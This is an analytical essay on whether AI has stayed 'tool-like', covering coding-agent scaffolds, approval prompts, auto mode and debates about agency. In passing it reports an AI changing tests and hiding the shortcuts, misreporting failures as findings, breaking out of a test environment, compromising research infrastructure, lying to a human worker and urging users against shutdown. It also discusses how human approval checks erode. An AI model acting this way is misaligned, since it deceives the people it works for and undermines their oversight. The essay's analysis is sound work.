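A model can write what an agent would do next, so a fairly short program, called the scaffold, is enough to make the model act. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a website's login test is failing and fix it.

The scaffold first assembles a text containing the goal, general instructions, and a list of available actions, such as reading a file or running a command, with the format for requesting each one. It sends this text to the model, which continues it. The continuation might include reasoning about the likely cause, followed by a tool call, here a request to run the login test. Up to this point, the model has only added to the text. The scaffold then detects the request and runs the test, as it would if a person had typed the command. It adds the result, perhaps an error on line 40 of some file, to the end of the text and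 sends everything back to the model. The model then outputs a request to read that file, and in later rounds requests to edit it and run the test again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message with no tool call, or when the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

Karnofsky's two-step program worked out an action and then either displayed or executed it. A scaffold can do either with each tool call the model makes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally asked the user by default to approve every file change and command. When these prompts are on, the scaffold displays the proposed action for a person to decide on, and when they are off, it executes the action at once. The model can be the same in both cases, so Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate the two steps.

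But a user can change the setting in a moment. Claude Code has an option that turns off every approval prompt, and its name includes the word "dangerously". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this option unsafe in most situations, but it also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20 per cent among new users to more than 40 per cent among those with at least 750 sessions, and the rate of interruptions rose from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking every step to monitoring the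 agent for problems.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, Claude makes the permission decisions itself, and automatic safeguards check actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as the main reason that users were approving 97 per cent of prompts. Most of those commands may have been harmless. A test described by Hyrax is more worrying, because every command in it was dangerous. Human testers stopped 143 out of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier stopped 937. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

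On these figures, step-by-step approval was a poor safeguard, and replacing it may well have made Claude Code safer. The change also removed the feature that made the product resemble a tool. People still do some checking. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, against 3 per cent of the individual prompts. A plan is closer to what Karnofsky wanted a tool to display, because a person can see from it what the system plans to do overall. Anthropic also reported that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, as the economic argument predicts, although the teams that chose to switch may already have differed from the others.

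### Agency from software and agency from training

People began building these loops within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, when someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. In the spring of 2023, AutoGPT and similar projects did this with GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and the program had the model break it into smaller tasks, attempt them, and write new tasks based on the results. The projects attracted a lot of interest, but they often repeated themselves or lost track of what they were doing. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to finish long jobs of this kind. It imitated somebody working through a list, and the program kept prompting it to continue.

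In late 2024, developers began to change the models themselves. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers extended the method to tasks that take many actions, such as repairing a program. If successful attempts involve trying again after an error or checking the work before stopping, the model becomes more likely to do these things.

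Agency that comes from a scaffold is easier to inspect than agency that comes from training, because people wrote the scaffold. An engineer can read the goal, log every tool call and see what the software does with it. Deleting the loop leaves a model that only produces text. A habit learned in training, such as persisting or finding ways around obstacles, is stored across the model's billions of parameters and stays with the model in any other scaffold. Developers can't read or delete it like a line of code, so they have to look for it by testing the model's behaviour or studying its internal activity. The two kinds of agency are not fully separate, since even a plain scaffold relies on the model to choose each step, and a simulated character can bring in goals that no engineer wrote down.

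*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. One would expect this behaviour if training rewards any method that works. But a single incident cannot show how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from a scaffold that gave the model a goal and the means to break out.

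Training of this kind also makes Karnofsky's switch hard to use. A model can be scored on completing a task only if something executes its actions, and there are far too many attempts for people to approve each step. A display-only setting in the finished product would not prevent harm during training. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a case where this mattered. On 20 July, the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

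By 2025 "agentic AI" had become a product category, and companies used the word "agent" for very different things. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's deep research as an "autonomous agent". It gathers information for five to 30 minutes and then reports what it has found. Its searches are actions, but the user decides what to do with the report, much as Karnofsky imagined. A coding agent that edits files without asking is further from his idea of a tool, yet it has the same label. Buyers can infer from the label that a model is running in some kind of loop, but not what it can change or who approves the changes.

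Coding agents have spread the fastest. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Companies now improve the model and the scaffold together. OpenAI updated the scaffold of its coding agent, Codex, when it released GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the two together completed web-browsing tasks 1.9 times faster than the previous version. That figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scaffold, which engineers can read, rather than from the model.

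### What agents could do by late 2026

The fullest figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers give agents a large share of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished these tasks without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

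For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task succeeded and left out cases with no clear outcome. The mix of tasks also changed over the year, so part of the later improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. In the six months before the report, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

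By October, agents at OpenAI were running for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Nobody could approve every step of that much work, so the economic argument describes ordinary practice there. The researchers still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and some of them complained about the agents' judgement. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself.

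Agents look less capable when the standard is whether an employer would accept the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and pointed out that a manager would still reject work at this level or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard, including the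 two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and count the project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good. At the index's launch, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, automated 15.8 per cent with an improved scaffold.

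With failure rates like these, having a person check the finished work is still worth the delay. So far, Epoch has given up that check only for basic chart-making. It dropped this task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

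## Whether the tool prediction came true: the verdicts and what divides them

In November 2021, well before language models could do a day's work, a user of the forum LessWrong asked how Karnofsky's 2012 essay looked after almost ten years. Gwern answered that the 2016 rebuttal still held, and cited military drones as evidence. The US Department of Defense had once promised that a human would authorise every lethal action. By 2021, according to Gwern, it asked only for looser principles such as traceability, and autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya.

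The drones support Gwern's economic argument, because an institution gave up human approval under pressure, but they aren't evidence about language models. Gwern made a separate point about those models, that GPT-3's skill at imitating agents had made the line between tool and agent hard to draw. Gwern compared agency to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which often turns up in systems whose designers never wanted it. Karnofsky had assumed that a programmer must add the step that makes a program act, but Gwern now thought that agency would emerge in any capable system unless developers worked to keep it out.

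### The verdicts of 2023

A month after GPT-4 came out, Ben West (2023) raised the question again on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). West wanted to know, among other things, whether safety plans that rely on AI being tool-like were promising.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, thought it was already clear that AI development was heading by default towards the kind of agents MIRI had feared. He thought people would have to coordinate to avoid building them.

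JP Addison thought both camps had been fairly wrong. A single model was useful for far more things than the tool camp would have predicted, yet it was "extremely non-agentic". This surprised Addison, who had expected such general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky's 2012 essay, Addison gave him more credit. Karnofsky had argued mainly that AI need not be an agent, and the systems of 2023 seemed to support that, although Addison still expected agents to arrive.

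Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the word "non-agentic". He argued that the models predict people, who are agents, and that Sydney, an early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that it depended on the comparison. GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock, but not compared with what one would expect of an AI that could pass the law school entrance exam. Addison added that its testers had to coax it into doing things that took only rudimentary agency.

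Both descriptions of GPT-4 were accurate, because the model had to be prodded through a task but could still come up with a deception in the middle of it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a test in which GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

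RobertM, another forum user, called the distinction between tools and agents confused, arguing that an AI's answers are useful because they let someone steer the world towards a narrow target. If a system plans better than people do, on this view, it hardly matters whether the system or a person carries out the plan. RobertM also quoted Gwern's warning against relying on human checks. Gwern argued that a tool's summary may leave out a drawback people would care about or present the plan in the most attractive light, and that users check less as they come to trust the tool.

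This is an objection to Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer, and it doesn't settle whether they are the default. RobertM admitted being unsure how to score the predictions. The objection also depends on how well readers can judge the plan. Someone who receives a bad plan for a database migration can usually spot the problem or undo the damage. In such cases, displaying a plan before executing it still offers real protection.

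A commenter on LessWrong credited Karnofsky with seemingly foreseeing early the boom in AI that generates text on request, but argued that Gwern's prediction was proving right in the end because companies were turning those models into agents as fast as they could.

### Kokotajlo's test

Kokotajlo also said he would consider himself "very wrong and very surprised" if, in April 2028, five years after his prediction, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take a long series of actions without humans, and could not learn online, meaning while in use. He made an exception if this happened because people had coordinated to slow the development of agents.

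These conditions count against him only if they all hold. The one about long series of actions has already failed, as OpenAI's figures for unaided research tasks show.

The word "autocomplete" is harder to apply. Leading models still write one token at a time, as GPT-3 did, but developers no longer train them only to predict text. This condition has failed too if the word describes how a model was trained, but it arguably still holds if the word describes how the model produces text.

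Kokotajlo's critics have their best case on online learning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes how a model usually trains for a time, then permanently stops learning once people start using it. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next one, who has to play after only reading them. Coding agents similarly summarise a long session and continue from the summary, which helps within a project but doesn't change the model's weights.

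Coordination has not held agents back so far either. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve and discussing the measure's drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn much of what makes them useful as agents, so a limit on loss alone could leave that stage unrestricted.

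Kokotajlo will almost certainly not have to call himself very wrong, but his test was lenient, since he would have failed it only if no agents had appeared at all. Passing it does not show that he was right to also claim that today's agents are "exactly" the ones MIRI worried about. MIRI had expected a system that maximises a utility function, and an agent that repairs a login page and then stops is not obviously such a system.

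### Most of the work by a predictor

The best case for the tool side is that AI agents exist but can get their intelligence from a part that has no goals. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compared intelligence to physical strength. He is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can walk 24 metres with a 300-kilogram load in under 20 seconds, but when he drives a forklift, he and the forklift together are stronger than she is. The part of a combined system that supplies its strength need not have any goals. Barak thought a language model could supply intelligence in the same way, to a person or to an AI agent built on top of it.

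Barak's reason was that, if more computation produces more intelligence, most of a model's intelligence should come from the stage that uses most of the computation. Pretraining can take trillions of steps because the text already exists, whereas a system that had to act and wait for a reward each time could take far fewer. He estimated that pretraining accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation in a model such as GPT-3.5. In his account, a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot, and a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would have the same structure. He did not deny that people would build such agents, or claim that humans must always stay in control of each step.

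Barak also concluded that if many agents with competing aims can all use the same forklift, a world with many powerful actors is more likely than one with a single dominant AI. He did not say such a world would be safer.

Since 2023 developers have spent far more on the adapter. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, which grew a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then shifted to training existing models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

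Barak's estimate that 99.9 per cent of computation goes into the base model is out of date for at least one product. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on a freely available Chinese base model, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of the total computation went into Cursor's own training, which leaves 15 per cent for the base model. Cursor's share includes other kinds of further training besides reinforcement learning, and a specialised coding model may be an extreme case. The largest companies rarely publish how they divide their computation.

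Reinforcement learning may account for a large share of the computation without accounting for a large share of the intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it uses computation inefficiently. Reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. He thinks it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of this but calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. If Ord is right, the base model still supplies most of the knowledge, and the later training teaches the system to work with it for longer, which is a large part of what makes the system an agent.

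So the forklift still fairly describes where a model's general knowledge comes from, and it supports Karnofsky's claim that general ability can exist without goals. It is a weaker argument for safety, because a forklift goes where its driver steers it, and post-training shapes the "driver" in an AI agent. Some people who think competition will turn predictors into agents still expect an agent with a predictor at its core to be easier to align than one trained from scratch to pursue rewards, because the predictor already understands what people mean.

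### The cauldron and the long task

That hope rests on how sensibly chatbots follow instructions, which the older arguments did not lead people to expect. Nate Soares had illustrated one of those arguments with the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and the broom is 99 per cent sure the cauldron is full. Another bucket would make it 99.9 per cent sure, raising its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999. Water on the floor does not affect the score, so the broom fetches the bucket. Being switched off would lower its expected score, so it also has a reason to resist that. A programmer can add a penalty for wet floors, but would then have to think of everything else that matters.

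A commenter on West's question said that a robot run by a language model, given the same order, would surely fill the cauldron without flooding the room or hurting anyone, and would stop when told to. Another pointed out that Google's PaLM-SayCan, a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language, was already an early example. If giving an AI a common-sense goal were as hard as the story suggests, GPT-4 should have made many absurdly literal mistakes, but it mostly didn't.

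Defenders of the example answered that the broom knows what "full" means but has the wrong goal, and that even a small task becomes dangerous when a system maximises the probability of completing it. Critics replied that small tasks do not require maximising anything, and that engineers were already getting models to do them through ordinary training. The defenders could still predict that ordinary training would stop working once systems made plans that people could not supervise. One defender also conceded that MIRI should have said more about "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers meant to give it.

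I would expect the literal-minded broom to be common by now if the old picture applied to language models, and it isn't.

Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or by changing the tests. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, users saw it hide these shortcuts in other files, which suggests that it knew they wanted something else. Its good grasp of instructions did not prevent the shortcuts, because training had rewarded passing the tests.

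Some people asked when those who had predicted agents would admit that language models don't want much. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that this was really the same fact. He argued that long tasks run into unforeseen obstacles, and that a system will fail if it drifts to a new target at each one. A system that succeeds must therefore keep returning to the same target, which is what he meant by wanting.

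Soares called this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which concerns only outward behaviour and doesn't imply feelings. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

He also claimed, while admitting he gave even less argument for it, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI might likewise pursue a mix of things that merely went along with success in training. It would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

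Critics thought Soares had overstated the connection. One argued that a person or an AI can write a novel with foreshadowing by deciding what will happen and then planting the hints, which takes a plan but no deep-seated desire. Another imagined repeatedly asking a language model how to reach X given the latest obstacle, and connecting its answers to something that carries them out. The whole system would want X in Soares's sense, but the model inside it would not, and it would help just as readily with the opposite of X.

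Models have since become much better at long tasks, and they persist more, as Soares expected. But most of that persistence serves the task a user has set, which fits his critics' view equally well. In the incidents that support his further claim, such as the cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models pursued something close to the reward in training. These incidents are not evidence of a stable goal that carries over from one job to the next.

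### Measuring how tool-like a system is

One of Soares's critics tried to turn the dispute into a bet. The critic gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that blinded readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the critic was 85 per cent confident that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The disagreement was about this second prediction, but nobody had said how to tell whether a system was as tool-like as GPT-4. The critic suggested polling researchers on how much the system seemed to want things. An opponent replied that the question was like asking what separates living from non-living matter, and that a precise answer was many scientific insights away.

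Another participant in that discussion defined "goal agnosticism" by two requirements. First, it must not be useful to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Second, randomly sampling its behaviour must have a negligible chance of producing a powerful optimiser that resists correction.

A calculator meets both requirements. If someone builds it into a machine that pursues a goal, the machine as a whole does not meet them, but the calculator is still a tool. Most base models qualify as tools by this standard, systems trained by reinforcement learning on rare and distant rewards do not, and chatbots trained on human ratings fall in between. The definition has an obvious gap, which its proposer acknowledged, because an idle rock also satisfies it.

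The word "unconditional" makes a useful distinction. A coding agent that tries ten ways to make a test pass may be doing so only because a user asked. If it also copied itself to another server regardless of what the user asked, that would look like an unconditional preference. Researchers could test for this by varying the instructions and seeing which outcomes the system still pursues. The requirement about random sampling is much harder to check, since dangerous behaviour might be too rare to show up in any practical number of samples, or might appear only in situations the testers did not think of.

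### Keeping AI a "mere tool"

Even if competition produces agents, developers might still decide to keep AI under human direction. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read that intention into OpenAI's 2025 statement *How We Think About Safety and Alignment*, and called the idea that AI can remain a "mere tool" its most important unstated assumption. The phrase is broader here than in Karnofsky's essay, since it covers agents that edit files and place orders, provided humans direct them and stay in control.

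Mowshowitz thought this worked for now but could not last, because people will give a goal to any model that lacks one and will take humans out of a process once they no longer add anything to it. Each decision may make sense to whoever makes it, so humans could gradually lose control without anyone misusing an AI or any AI disobeying. Others have pointed out that buyers want control as well as power, since no army wants a weapon that kills its own soldiers. But that is a reason to build obedient agents, not a reason to stop at tools.

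OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, keeps models under human direction but requires more than obedience. It bases model behaviour on faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight. It treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, and requires models to use judgement where instructions give no guidance, which Google Maps never had to do.

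Recent advocates of non-agentic AI do not expect it to arrive by itself. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without acting in it, as an alternative to the agents that companies were already building. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant defended a temporary restriction to tools, which a small group of leading developers could agree to while they used tools to work out how to make agents safe. Another replied that a complete pause would be easier to enforce, because a small move from tools towards agents is harder to detect than a breach of a pause.

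David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher, objects to training models to present themselves as mere tools with no internal states. When developers do this, he said on the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, "we're actually training them to lie to us and lie to themselves". He thought a system this capable must have developed opinions of its own. He described GPT-5.2 as extremely deceptive in claiming to have no preferences, and he believed that Anthropic's approach of treating Claude more like a creature made its models more trustworthy overall.

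Someone who runs workshops on digital wellbeing responded in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that the word "tool" protects users by reminding them not to let a chatbot replace friends or professionals. The writer added that people can learn that a tool may give false answers. This doesn't answer Dalrymple's point, because a company can tell users to treat a product as a tool without training the product to deny having preferences.

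Whether GPT-5.2's denial that it has preferences is a lie depends on whether it has any. The coin-toss experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed a preference in the behaviourist sense, whatever the model may or may not feel. If GPT-5.2 behaves the same way, its flat denial is inaccurate. But Dalrymple reported an impression from questioning the model, and an experiment like the one on Claude would be a better test.
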